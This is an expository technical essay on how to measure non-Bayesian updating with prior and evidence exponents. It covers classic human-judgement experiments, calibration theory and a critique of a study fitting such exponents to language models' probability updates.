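The outer power γ is a joint exponent, so it changes the model's confidence in its top answer but not the ranking. For a given prior and evidence, the ranking depends only on the trust ratio τ. For this patient, the prior odds are four to one against infection, so "infection" comes first only if 9^τ is greater than 4, which requires τ > 0.63. Exponents of 1 for the prior and 0.5 for the evidence give infection a probability of 43%. Doubling both lowers it to 36%, but the top answer stays the same because the trust ratio is still 0.5. A trust ratio of 1 means that the two exponents are equal, but a model is Bayesian only if both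 are 1.

A single update is not enough to determine both exponents. The model that moved from 20% to 43% might have given the evidence half its proper weight, but a prior exponent of 1.79 with an evidence exponent of 1 gives the same posterior. In *Two base rates, two weights*, Shavit (2026) points out that when people revise their beliefs too little, this alone doesn't show whether they overweight the prior or underweight the evidence. When the prior is 50%, its log-odds are zero, so the prior exponent has no effect. Estimating the two exponents separately therefore requires questions on which the prior and the evidence vary independently.

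### Exponents in human judgement

Psychologists fitted exponents to people's judgements about sixty years before anyone applied them to language models. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that people usually changed their probabilities by less than Bayes' rule prescribes, a pattern they called conservatism. In a typical task, one bag holds 70 red and 30 blue poker chips, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws chips from it, putting each one back. After each draw, participants give the odds that the chosen bag is the mostly red one. A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, or about 2.33, in favour of that bag.

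Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, gives the model that he and Phillips used:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × prior odds

Here c is an evidence exponent, and the prior exponent is fixed at 1. For 12 of Phillips and Edwards's participants, its average value depended strongly on the contents of the bags. The last two columns of the table show what the model implies after a sample with four more red chips than blue:

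| Bags | Average evidence exponent | Bayes' rule | With that exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 1.42 | 69% | 76% |
| 70–30 | 0.52 | 97% | 85% |
| 85–15 | 0.32 | 99.9% | 90% |

The participants over-updated on weak evidence and under-updated on strong evidence. Fitting a single exponent to each person would have hidden this, because the exponent varied by a factor of more than four with the strength of the evidence. Exponents also varied between people, ranging from 0.27 to 2.27 when Phillips repeated the task with six others.

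Phillips wanted to know whether people are conservative because they misjudge each piece of evidence or because they judge the pieces well but combine them badly. His six participants were editors at the University of Michigan's student newspaper, and the evidence was pairs of letters, such as "th", from their own editorials. Each editor estimated how much more often each of 30 pairs began a word than ended one, or the reverse. The editors then saw ten pairs in succession, all from the beginnings of words or all from the ends, and after each pair they gave the odds that they were seeing beginnings rather than ends.

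An evidence exponent is the slope of someone's likelihood ratios against the true ones on a log scale. When the editors estimated the ratios directly for the second time, their slopes averaged 0.67, but the ratios implied by their changing odds had an average slope of only 0.16. They judged single pairs of letters imperfectly and lost much more of the information when combining the pairs. Edwards's remedy was to have people estimate the likelihood ratios and let a computer multiply them. A low exponent alone doesn't show whether someone misjudged the individual pieces of evidence or combined them badly.

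In 1980 the economist David Grether used a model with a separate weight for the prior. Grether (1980), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, was testing psychologists' claim that people ignore base rates, meaning how common something is before any specific evidence about it. In the notation used here, his regression is

log posterior odds = constant + β × log likelihood ratio + γ × log prior odds + error

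If people ignored base rates completely, γ would be 0. Grether's participants saw a sample and guessed which of two sources it came from, without giving a probability. He therefore fitted the equation to their choices, which show the relative weights of prior and evidence more clearly than the absolute weights. The psychologists' prediction held for participants who were inexperienced or had no financial incentive, but the evidence for the others was less clear.

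The model has since become a standard description of non-Bayesian updating. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual names for the biases the exponents describe. A prior exponent below 1 is called base-rate neglect, and one above 1 is called overweighting of the prior. An evidence exponent below 1 is called under-inference, and one above 1 is called over-inference. The paper's α is the prior exponent, not the joint exponent.

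In eight later sets of experiments, participants updated their beliefs after each new piece of evidence. The estimated evidence exponents ranged from 0.25 to 1.23, with a weighted average of 0.53. The prior exponents ranged from 0.51 to 1.88 and averaged 0.88. People can show both conservatism and base-rate neglect at once, even though the two can sound like opposite errors, because each concerns a different exponent. Someone with the two average exponents would put the patient's probability of infection at 49%, which would narrowly lead to the wrong choice. This is only an illustration, because the exponents vary too widely to predict any particular person's estimate.

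### When the exponent should be below 1

A researcher who counts the same evidence twice can calculate an evidence exponent of 0.5 for a model that answered correctly. In the earlier example, the exponent of 0.5 was an error, because the model answered 43% when the correct answer was 69%. Suppose that instead of one test with a likelihood ratio of 9, the model reads two doctors' reports that the patient has the infection, each with a ratio of 3. If the doctors worked independently, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 = 9 and the correct posterior is again 69%. If the second doctor merely copied the first, the second report adds nothing, so the combined ratio is 3 and the correct posterior is 43%. Multiplying the two ratios in that case would give an exponent of 0.5 for a model that correctly answered 43%.

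When n reports are identical copies, the correct evidence exponent is 1/n. When reports are partly dependent, it lies between 1/n and 1. Suppose each of two doctors' reports has a 75% chance of being positive if the patient has the infection and a 25% chance if not, and there is an even chance that the second doctor copied the first. Two positive reports then have a combined likelihood ratio of 4.2, compared with 9 if they were independent. The correct exponent is therefore 0.65, and a prior of 20% should rise to 51%.

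Statisticians use exponents below 1 when they don't trust the probabilities in their own models. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs the likelihood, which requires a model of how the data arose, and in practice that model is often wrong. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, start instead from a loss function, which measures how badly each hypothesis fits the data. The update becomes

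posterior ∝ prior × exp(−w × loss)

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the last factor becomes likelihood^w, so the weight w is an evidence exponent and the prior exponent is 1. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) describes w as a learning rate and warns that too large a value makes the posterior too concentrated, exaggerating how much the data have shown. For other kinds of loss, w = 1 has no special status because the loss has no natural scale. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore stresses that w must be calibrated against the prior for the posterior to keep its meaning as a probability.

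In 2017 the statisticians Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed that ordinary updating can go badly wrong. They fitted regression models that assumed equal random noise in every observation to data in which the noise varied. As the data accumulated, Bayes' rule gave more weight to increasingly complicated and inaccurate models. To correct this, they put an exponent on the likelihood and learned its value from the data.

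Farmer and colleagues relate their formula to this form of generalised updating, but the two only partly match. Generalised updating applies the exponent to the evidence alone, while their formula applies a joint exponent to both the prior and the evidence. The two are equivalent only when the prior gives every answer the same probability. The statistical case for an evidence exponent below 1 therefore doesn't by itself justify a joint exponent below 1.

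*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies the same correction in a forecasting system built on a language model. One version of the system estimates how likely each new piece of evidence would be under each outcome, then updates the log-odds explicitly. It multiplies each log likelihood ratio by a coefficient, set at 0.35 in one comparison, so a likelihood ratio of 9 counts as 2.2. The prompts for these estimates already include the earlier evidence, which should account for some of the overlap between sources, so the low coefficient may also be correcting likelihood ratios that were too extreme. Its exact value is weak evidence because the researchers chose it using the same questions they used to test the system.

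A reader can also have good reason to discount what a source says. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) considers an observer who is told that a coin has probability s of landing heads. The observer believes that the source is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative, so before seeing any flips, the right prediction is

r × s + (1 − r)/2

If the source claims 90% and the observer gives it an 80% chance of being right, the observer predicts 82%. The evidence exponent is then 0.69, relative to taking the claim at face value. If the source claims 99%, the observer predicts 89% and the exponent falls to 0.46. The observer follows Bayes' rule in both cases, but the exponent is below 1 and shrinks as the claim becomes more extreme. Phillips and Edwards's participants showed a similar decline with stronger evidence, although they knew the contents of the bags and had less reason for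 doubt.

Users sometimes ask for a non-Bayesian exponent. Cheng and colleagues wanted language models to imitate people with different biases in a persuasion game based on historical London criminal trials. Large models could approximately follow several updating rules given in the prompt, including Grether's. If a user tells a model to imitate someone who neglects base rates, its prior exponent should be below 1.

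Exponents above 1 can be correct too. If the true likelihood ratio of the patient's test is 27 and the researcher records it as 9, a Bayesian model will have an evidence exponent of 1.5. An exponent other than 1 is therefore evidence of a mistake only when there is reason to believe that the prior and likelihood ratio in the calculation are right. An update can also be wrong when the exponent is 1. A model that counts the copied medical report as independent evidence has an exponent of 1 when measured against a ratio of 9, but it ends at 69% when it should have ended at 43%.

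## How a calibrated model can depart from Bayes' rule

If a model's posteriors are calibrated but its joint exponent is not 1, then, apart from a few trivial exceptions, its priors are wrong, its likelihoods are wrong, or its exponent varies between cases. Here, a prior is correct if it matches frequencies. For example, a prior of 20% is correct if 20% of such patients have the infection.

### When the two measures agree

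Let q be the Bayesian posterior for a case. If the prior and likelihoods are correct, q is also the share of such cases in which the hypothesis is true. A model with a joint exponent α states

p = q^α / (q^α + (1 − q)^α)

For any α above 0, p rises whenever q rises, so all cases with the same p also have the same q, and the hypothesis is true in a fraction q of them. Calibration therefore requires p = q. But the log-odds of p are α times the log-odds of q, so p equals q only if α is 1 or q is 0%, 50% or 100%.

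With an exponent of 1.16, the model assigns a 72% probability of infection to patients who test positive, of whom 69% are infected. It assigns 1.5% to patients who test negative, of whom 2.7% are infected. Both probabilities are too extreme, and no other cases with the same assigned probability offset the errors.

The result also holds for confidence in the top answer when there are many options. On every question except those where all the answers that are still possible are tied, an exponent above 1 raises the top answer's probability and an exponent between 0 and 1 lowers it. For a given exponent, the errors all have the same sign, so they can't cancel across questions.

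Under these conditions, a researcher could find the exponent α without asking for a prior, because α equals the temperature T at which temperature scaling corrects the model's answers. For forecaster B, both are 2.12.

Real measurements only partly fit this picture. Farmer and colleagues compare four ways of prompting, for which the exponent rises from 1.03 to 1.26 and the ECE rises with it, from 0.11 to 0.21. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. If the three conditions held, an exponent of 1.03 could shift any probability by at most about two percentage points, even on a question with ten options, so most of the 0.11 error must have another source, such as wrong priors or an exponent that varies between questions.

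### A model that ignores the evidence

A model that gives every patient a 20% probability of infection, whatever the test result, is perfectly calibrated if one in five patients is infected. Its prior exponent is 1 and its evidence exponent is 0, so no single joint exponent describes it. To produce 20% each time, the joint exponent would have to be −1.71 after a positive test and 0.39 after a negative one.

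The table compares this model with one that gives the evidence half its proper weight and one that follows Bayes' rule. All three start from the correct prior of 20% and receive results from the same test as before.

| Evidence exponent | After a positive test | After a negative test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 8% | 80% | 0.105 | 0.095 |
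| 1 | 69% | 3% | 90% | 0 | 0.075 |

ECE ranks the model that ignores the test level equal to the Bayesian model and above the model that makes some use of the test level. The Brier score correctly ranks the Bayesian model first and the model that ignores the test level last. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, likewise conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

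A weather forecaster can even guarantee calibration in the long run without any knowledge of meteorology, using only a record of whether it rained on earlier days, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) explains why with a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who decides when it rains. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, which may involve chance, he could announce the true probability each day and be calibrated. The minimax theorem says that in such games it doesn't matter which side has to commit to a strategy first, so one forecasting strategy must work against every rainmaker. This strategy chooses some forecasts at random, and N³ days are enough to reduce the calibration error to 1/N, so an error of 0.1 takes at most 1,000 days.

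### Errors that cancel

A model can also respond to evidence and stay calibrated while getting every update wrong. For example, each question in a set might have two possible answers, both with a prior of 50%, and evidence that favours one of them. On half the questions the evidence is weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the favoured answer is right 60% of the time. On the other half the ratio is 4, and the favoured answer is right 80% of the time. If the model always gives the favoured answer a probability of 70%, it is calibrated, because that answer is right 70% of the time overall.

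The model's log-odds always move by 0.85. The weak evidence justifies a move of 0.41 and the strong evidence a move of 1.39, so the exponents are about 2.1 and 0.6. The joint exponent and the evidence exponent are the same here because the prior is 50%. A researcher who fitted a single exponent to all the questions by least squares would get 0.73 and might conclude that the model under-updates, although it over-updates on half of them.

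Accuracy can't reveal the problem, because a Bayesian would choose the same answers. The model's Brier score is only slightly worse, at 0.21 compared with 0.20 for the Bayesian. The loss is greater for a user who acts only when the probability exceeds 75%. That user should act in half the cases, but would never act when relying on this model.

Phillips and Edwards's participants made errors of this kind. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that people over-update on signals that are right less than about 64% of the time and under-update on more reliable ones.

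Large errors can also cancel in data from language models. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examine a predictor that estimates whether answers from the model Qwen3-8B are correct. They had already adjusted it to be calibrated on each topic. Among computer-security answers that it scored between 70% and 80%, its mean confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right. When Qwen's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Mean confidence was almost the same in the two groups, at 75.6% and 76.4%. This shows how large the errors behind a good calibration figure can be, although it doesn't measure updating, because the predictor gave no probability before seeing the reasoning.

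### A wrong prior that the update corrects

In the examples so far, the model starts from a correct prior. Suppose instead that it gives a hypothesis a probability of 90% when the correct probability is 75%. It then sees evidence that favours or counts against the hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 3. The evidence favours the hypothesis in 75% of cases where the hypothesis is true and 25% of cases where it is false. The table shows the results for prior exponents of 0.5 and 1, with an evidence exponent of 1 in both cases.

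| | Correct probability | Prior exponent 0.5 | Both exponents 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| After evidence in favour | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| After evidence against | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The exponent of 0.5 takes the square root of the prior odds, which turns 9 into 3, the odds of a 75% probability, so the model's posteriors are exactly right. Its updates would still look strange, because its probability doesn't change after favourable evidence and drops by 40 points after unfavourable evidence. On average it falls by 15 points, and an observer can detect a predictable change like this without knowing any of the answers.

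Conversely, the model with both exponents at 1 updates exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but it assigns a probability of 96% where 90% is right and 75% where 50% is right. Its ECE of 0.13 comes entirely from its prior. An exponent of 1 is therefore no evidence that a model's probabilities are calibrated.

The correction in the middle column can work for many priors at once. If a model's prior log-odds are always twice what they should be, it gives priors of 90%, 50% and 10% where the correct values are 75%, 50% and 25%, and a prior exponent of 0.5 corrects all three. A low evidence exponent can offset overestimated likelihood ratios in the same way.

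Recalibrating a model's priors alone can therefore make its updates look worse. If a researcher corrected the 90% in the last column to 75% and left the posteriors unchanged, the model would appear to have moved from 75% to 96% on evidence that justifies a move only to 90%. Atwell and colleagues found that calibrating only the priors increased the measured departure from Bayes' rule, while adjusting the posteriors to match reduced it.

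### Calibration in every case

An obvious objection to these examples is that a properly calibrated model can't depart from Bayes' rule. The examples use a lenient test, which counts a model as calibrated if its answers are right on average at each stated probability. A stricter test would sort cases by their prior and their evidence, and require the stated probability to match the frequency within every combination. Only the Bayesian posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given everything the model has seen, can pass that test. Fedorova and colleagues make the point more generally. If every possible input is its own group, a predictor that is calibrated on all the groups must be the best possible one.

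The mathematics is correct, and two of the examples fail the stricter test. In one, 20% is wrong both for patients who test positive and for those who test negative. In the other, 70% is ten points too high for the half of the questions with weaker evidence and ten too low for the half with stronger evidence.

The model that starts at 90% and has a prior exponent of 0.5 still passes the strict test, because its posteriors are correct in every combination. Calibration after the evidence depends only on the model's posteriors, however finely the cases are grouped, while an exponent also depends on its priors. To rule out this example, the researcher has to apply the strict test to the priors as well. If the prior and the posterior are both correct in every case, the log-odds must move by exactly the log likelihood ratio, as Bayes' rule requires.

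### Dawid's well-calibrated Bayesian

If perfect calibration implies correct posteriors, does Bayesian updating imply calibration? In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain each day and finds out the next day whether it rained. The forecaster derives all his forecasts from one probability distribution over everything he might observe, updating it by Bayes' rule. His probabilities are therefore coherent, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability.

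A tester now picks days by any method that uses only information available when the forecaster spoke. The tester might take all the days with a forecast near 30%, or all the days that follow rain. Let πₖ be the average forecast over the days picked up to day k, and pₖ the share of them on which it rained. Dawid proved that if the tester never stops picking days, then

pₖ − πₖ → 0

with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own distribution. The reason is that each forecast is the forecaster's expected value for the next outcome. By his own reckoning, the error each day averages zero whatever has happened before, so the errors wash out in the long run. A tester who can't see the next day's weather has no way to choose days that would prevent this.

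The theorem guarantees calibration only according to the forecaster's own distribution, not in fact. For example, suppose the model with the 90% prior and both exponents at 1 assigns probability 1 to the hypothesis being true in 90% of such cases. It then also assigns probability 1 to its answers of 96% being right 96% of the time, but they are actually right 90% of the time.

Dawid found this troubling. Suppose the forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of the temperatures turn out to be higher. To remain coherent, he must still give the next one a 50% chance of exceeding his median. If he learns from his record and adjusts his forecasts, he becomes incoherent. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own distributions as provisional and replace them when they fail, even though doing so is incoherent. Joseph Kadane replied, in a comment published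 with Dawid's paper, that coherence requires only internal consistency. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day is coherent but will soon be wrong. Kadane also doubted that anyone could write down the distribution the theorem requires, since it would have to account for every future observation and scientific discovery.

Dawid also shows how a forecaster can follow Bayes' rule, be calibrated overall and still miss an important pattern. The forecaster assumes that every day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of other days, and at first considers all values of that chance equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, Bayes' rule gives a forecast of (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose that rain follows 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. It then rains on half of all days, the forecast settles near 50%, and the forecaster is calibrated. A tester who picks only the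 days after rain finds that it rains on 80% of them. The forecaster updates correctly given his assumptions, but he assumes that yesterday's weather doesn't affect today's.

Dawid left open whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated whatever the weather did. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none can be. Once the forecaster has fixed his distribution, an adversary can work out each day's forecast and give rain a different probability. The strategy that wins the game against the rainmaker avoids this problem because it randomises its forecasts, so no one can know them in advance. A forecaster using it can be guaranteed calibration even while ignoring every clue about the weather, a guarantee that a Bayesian doesn't have.

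Dawid's theorem also depends on feedback, and a model that takes a benchmark test usually gets none. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, find that without feedback, a coherent forecaster who regards events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if he also regards them as independent. For example, a model might answer 100 questions from one reference book that it thinks has a 70% chance of being right about all of them and a 30% chance of being wrong about all of them. Stating 70% confidence in each answer is coherent, but the model should expect to get either 100 right or none, not the 70 that calibration requires.

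### What a calibrated update must be

Grünwald and Halpern (2014) ask in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* which ways of updating are calibrated. In the simplest case, the true probabilities are known. A rule is then calibrated if each answer it gives is the correct probability given only that the evidence was one of the pieces that lead to that answer. A calibrated rule is therefore always Bayes' rule applied to some description of the evidence, but that description may be less detailed than the evidence.

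This explains the earlier examples. The model that gives 20% to every patient has the correct posterior for someone who knows that a test took place but not the result. The model that always says 70% has the correct posterior for someone who knows which answer the evidence favours but not how strongly. Its failure to distinguish weak evidence from strong produces both of its exponents, 2.1 and 0.6, even though they look like opposite biases.

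Grünwald and Halpern's theorem extends the idea to an agent who doesn't know the true probabilities and instead considers a set of distributions possible. Updating turns one set into another. An agent can be calibrated just by using a set too wide to be useful. Suppose the agent knows that two quantities are always equal and observes one of them. A rule that ignores the observation and allows any probability for the other quantity is still calibrated, even though the observation reveals its value. Grünwald and Halpern therefore call a calibrated rule "sharply calibrated" if no other calibrated rule gives sets that are never wider and sometimes narrower.

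They prove that if the original set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, then every sharply calibrated rule sorts the possible evidence into groups and applies Bayes' rule to the group containing the observed evidence. An earlier version, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007), states the theorem without the convexity condition. The later version includes an example of a non-convex set for which ordinary Bayesian updating isn't calibrated. Ordinary updating, which puts each piece of evidence in its own group, is sharply calibrated if the set is both convex and "rectangular". Rectangular roughly means that the agent can combine any view it considers possible about how likely each piece of evidence is with any view it considers possible about what that evidence implies.

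The theorem doesn't require the groups to be small. When the agent considers only one distribution, each answer is a single probability, so no answer is narrower than another. Grünwald and Halpern point out that ignoring the evidence then counts as sharply calibrated.

A calibrated model can depart from Bayes' rule in two ways. It may give the same answer for pieces of evidence that should lead to different answers. If it doesn't, its posteriors are correct given everything it has seen, so any exponent other than 1 must come from a wrong prior or likelihood ratio in the calculation. More calibration data, sorted into finer groups, can expose the first problem but not the second.

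### Multicalibration and the limits of ordinary tests

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, a condition stronger than calibration on average but weaker than calibration in every case. A predictor is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap, if it is calibrated to within some tolerance inside each group.

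The idea comes from research on fairness. A lender could give everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. These predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they harm the members who would repay. Protecting every subgroup would amount to perfect prediction, which is impossible from a limited sample, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues protect every sufficiently large group that a computation of limited complexity could identify from the data.

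Their algorithm builds such a predictor by repeated correction. Fedorova and colleagues describe a common version that finds the group and stated probability where the error matters most, given its size and the number of cases. It replaces the stated probability there with the observed frequency, then searches again. Each correction lowers the Brier score. In the example where the model always gives 70%, adding groups for weak and strong evidence would lead the algorithm to replace 70% with 60% for weak evidence and 80% for strong evidence.

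The benefit depends on which groups are used. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on features of the written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. This reduced the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with using topics alone. They also prove that extra groups can lower the score only if they carry information about the predictor's errors that the existing groups lack, and note that adding groups does not always help.

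Checking several features one at a time is not enough either. *Predictions as statements and decisions* points out that forecasts can agree with the frequencies at each stated probability, and also for each value of a signal, yet be wrong for combinations of the two. For example, a model might receive equal numbers of laboratory results and scans, and answer 40% half the time and 60% half the time for each:

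| Evidence | Model says | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | 40% | 50% |
| Laboratory result | 60% | 50% |
| Scan | 40% | 30% |
| Scan | 60% | 70% |

When the model answers 40%, the event happens 40% of the time, and when it answers 60%, the event happens 60% of the time. Its average answer is also correct for both laboratory results and scans, at 50%. But its answer in each of the four rows is off by ten points. The model should have ignored the laboratory results and trusted the scans more.

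Most calibration tests of language models group answers only by stated probability. A test that instead grouped them by prior and strength of evidence, with ten levels of each, would have 100 groups. Each group would need about 100 answers for a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test would need 10,000 questions. ConfidenceBench has 200, enough for two per group.

Even in a very large test, researchers would have to decide which cases count as the same. This is easy with poker chips, because the experimenter can repeat a draw with the same likelihood ratio as often as needed, but then Bayes' rule already gives the correct posterior without waiting for outcomes. A news report or a patient's history occurs only once. Dawid doubted that anyone could pick out days that were identical in all relevant respects, or that different forecasters would agree on the choice. Researchers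 who group written evidence by its strength face the same difficulty, because they must first judge how strong each piece is.

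## Estimating the exponent from a model's answers

The exponents that Farmer and colleagues estimated for language models depend heavily on how strong they took the evidence to be.

### A single update

Farmer and colleagues took questions from four collections: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), TheoremQA (problems that require a theorem), MMLU-Pro (a wide range of academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Each question came with a fixed list of candidate answers. The main models were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The model first gave each candidate a probability, with the probabilities summing to 1. The researchers then showed it the result of a verification step that supported one of the candidates, and the model gave new probabilities.

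To turn the verification result into numbers, the researchers assigned 0.9 to the verified answer and divided the remaining 0.1 among the others. This conversion is the evidence encoding. With four options, each unverified answer gets 0.033, so the encoding treats the result as 27 times as probable if the verified answer is right as it would be if any particular rival were right. The last step is a regression, which finds the α and c that best fit the model's answers in

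log posterior of i = α × (log prior of i + log evidence for i) + c

The constant c stands in for the rescaling that makes the posteriors sum to 1.

For example, a model might start with 25% on each of four answers and finish with 94% on the verified one and 2% on each of the others. The verified answer is then 47 times as probable as each other answer. The encoding justified a ratio of 27, so the joint exponent is log 47 / log 27, or about 1.17.

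Testing two models on four collections gave eight estimates, which ranged from 1.03 to 1.31 and averaged 1.163. For a model that starts with 25% on each answer, Bayes' rule with this encoding puts the verified answer at 90%. The lowest estimate would put it at 91% and the highest at 96%. On this reading, both models over-updated slightly.

The main experiment used stated probabilities. As a check, Farmer and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose token probabilities they could read, on 191 GPQA Diamond questions. Stated and token probabilities showed similar trends, though the estimates from token probabilities varied more.

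### How the encoding sets the exponent

A model may treat a verifier as more accurate than the 90% a researcher assumes. If it starts with four equally probable answers and treats the verifier as right 97% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.01 = 97, and a correct update takes it to 97%. A researcher who encodes the same evidence at 0.9 uses a ratio of 27 and calculates an evidence exponent of log 97 / log 27 = 1.39. The exponent is above 1 because the two assumed accuracies differ, not because the model over-updates.

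The table shows the exponent this model would appear to have under different encodings, next to the estimates Farmer and colleagues obtained by reanalysing the same answers with other strengths.

| Strength assigned to the verified answer | Likelihood ratio (four options) | Exponent of a model that finishes at 97% | Estimate from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 3.1 | 4.02 | 1.46 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
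| 0.97 | 97 | 1.00 | not given |
| 0.99 | 297 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The models' answers are identical in every row of the last column, yet they count as over-updating at 0.51 and under-updating at 0.99. The estimates fall more slowly than in the worked example because the formula adds the log of the prior to the log of the evidence, and the encoding changes only the evidence. If every prior had been even, the estimate for four-option questions would have fallen to a fifth of its starting value. It fell to about half, so some priors must have been uneven.

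The prior can also change the joint exponent without any change in how the model treats evidence. If the model that trusts the verifier 97% of the time starts with 85% on the verified answer and 5% on each rival, its joint exponent at an encoding of 0.9 is 1.21 instead of 1.39. A difference in joint exponents between two sets of questions may therefore come from how much the model knew beforehand.

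Accuracy in the experiment was above 99%, which neither model could be expected to reach unaided on questions as hard as those in GPQA Diamond, so the verification must have pointed to the right answer almost every time. Encoding the strength of the evidence as 0.99 would therefore be more accurate than encoding it as 0.9. At 0.99 the estimated exponent is 0.70, which suggests under-updating. Whether this would be a mistake depends on what the models could know about the verifier. A model that has no way to tell that a verifier is almost never wrong is right to update less.

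In their revised version, Farmer and colleagues describe a more general encoding for evidence that arrives as scores, such as a verifier's confidence or the relevance of a retrieved document:

evidence for i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the score of answer i, and T is a temperature that the researcher sets. The log of the evidence is sᵢ/T minus a constant, so doubling T halves every difference in log evidence and doubles the evidence exponent that fits the same answers. The size of the exponent therefore can't be interpreted without an independent reason to prefer one T. The revised version also now describes the numbers from 0.51 to 0.99 as powers applied to the evidence weights instead of as the probability assigned to the verified answer.

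A researcher can avoid an arbitrary encoding in two ways. One is to state in the prompt how often the verifier is right, which gives the model and the researcher the same likelihood ratio. The other is to use the model's own likelihoods, as Atwell and colleagues did, but an exponent of 1 would then not be evidence that those likelihoods are accurate.

### Problems with the estimate of 1.163

At an encoding of 0.9, a single regression on all the answers gives 1.028, well below the average of 1.163. This is as low as the lowest of the eight separate estimates, so a weighted average could reach it only if nearly all the weight fell on that estimate. A likelier explanation is that the pooled regression uses the same constant c for every question, although the right constant depends on the number of options. Differences between the collections can then distort the slope. For a choice between two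 answers with a Bayesian posterior of 90%, an exponent of 1.163 gives 92.8%, which is a noticeable over-update, while 1.028 gives 90.5%, which is hardly any.

The sample is also smaller than it first appears. Farmer and colleagues give a total of 4,975 problems, but they excluded 1,054 of these, all Gemini records, from the main analysis, leaving 3,921. In the revised version, they explain that Gemini 2.5 sometimes gave fallback responses, which made it hard to extract probabilities consistently, but they still give the total as 4,975. They also report about 130,000 observations of individual candidate answers there, but list 5,000 observations in the table of results by collection, and do not reconcile the two figures.

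Many of the priors were close to even, which makes it almost impossible to estimate separate exponents for the prior and the evidence. For example, a model might give the verified answer 28% and each of three rivals 24%. With an evidence exponent of 1, its posterior for the verified answer would be 90.0% if it ignored its prior, 91.3% if it used the prior correctly and 92.5% if it counted the prior twice. These cases would be very hard to tell apart if the model answered in whole percentages or its answers varied by a point or two between attempts.

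Farmer and colleagues report a condition number of 4,952 for the regression with two exponents. A condition number measures how much small changes in the data can move the estimated coefficients. It is 1 when the data separate the coefficients perfectly, and a value in the thousands means the two exponents are very poorly determined. Using a single exponent avoids this problem only by assuming that the prior and the evidence have equal weight, an assumption that a test of updating should check.

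Equal priors also prevent the data from testing the formula. If all four answers start at 25% and the encoding is always 0.9, the quantity that multiplies α takes only two values, one for the verified answer and one for its rivals. A line can always pass through the averages at two values, so the regression would fit equally well if the model applied a power to the evidence, added a fixed number of percentage points, or always replied "94%" when it saw a verified answer. Farmer and colleagues report an R² of 0.76, so the line accounts for 76% of the variation in the log posteriors. Much of that could come from the models raising the verified answer and lowering the rest. To test whether a power is the right description, the researchers would have to show the models evidence of several known strengths, as Phillips and Edwards did with bags of poker chips.

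The analysis also leaves out some of the largest updates. The revised version excludes "degenerate" probability distributions because the logarithm of zero is undefined. These would normally include answers of 100% for one candidate and 0% for the others. If those answers followed a verification result, dropping them makes the models' updates look smaller than they were. Replacing 0% with a small positive number would keep them in the data, but the estimated exponent would then depend on that number.

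### What the revised version changed

In the revised version, Farmer and colleagues make weaker claims about what α is. They now call it a "condition-specific empirical descriptor" and conclude that no single value fits every setting. They have dropped the trust ratio and a theorem about the stability of repeated updates. They still claim that the same approximate relationship between log probabilities appears under many conditions.

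The figure of 1.163 remains but is now labelled as the slope of a pooled regression. The exponents by collection are 1.05 for MMLU-Pro, 1.12 for TheoremQA, 1.18 for GPQA Diamond and 1.26 for ARC-Challenge. In an appendix, however, the median exponents for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 are below 1 under all four prompts, including the one called the baseline. They are 0.84, 0.72, 0.61 and 0.54 for GPT-5.2, and 0.77, 0.71, 0.68 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4. A reader of the appendix alone would conclude that both models state less extreme probabilities than Bayes' rule prescribes.

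The appendix also estimates GPT-5.2's exponent in two ways on 30 GPQA Diamond questions. The median was about 1.06 from stated probabilities and 0.80 from token probabilities. With so few questions the exact gap is uncertain, but the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1. The similar trends in Llama are therefore less reassuring, because two methods can both produce a rising line and still differ on whether the model over-updates.

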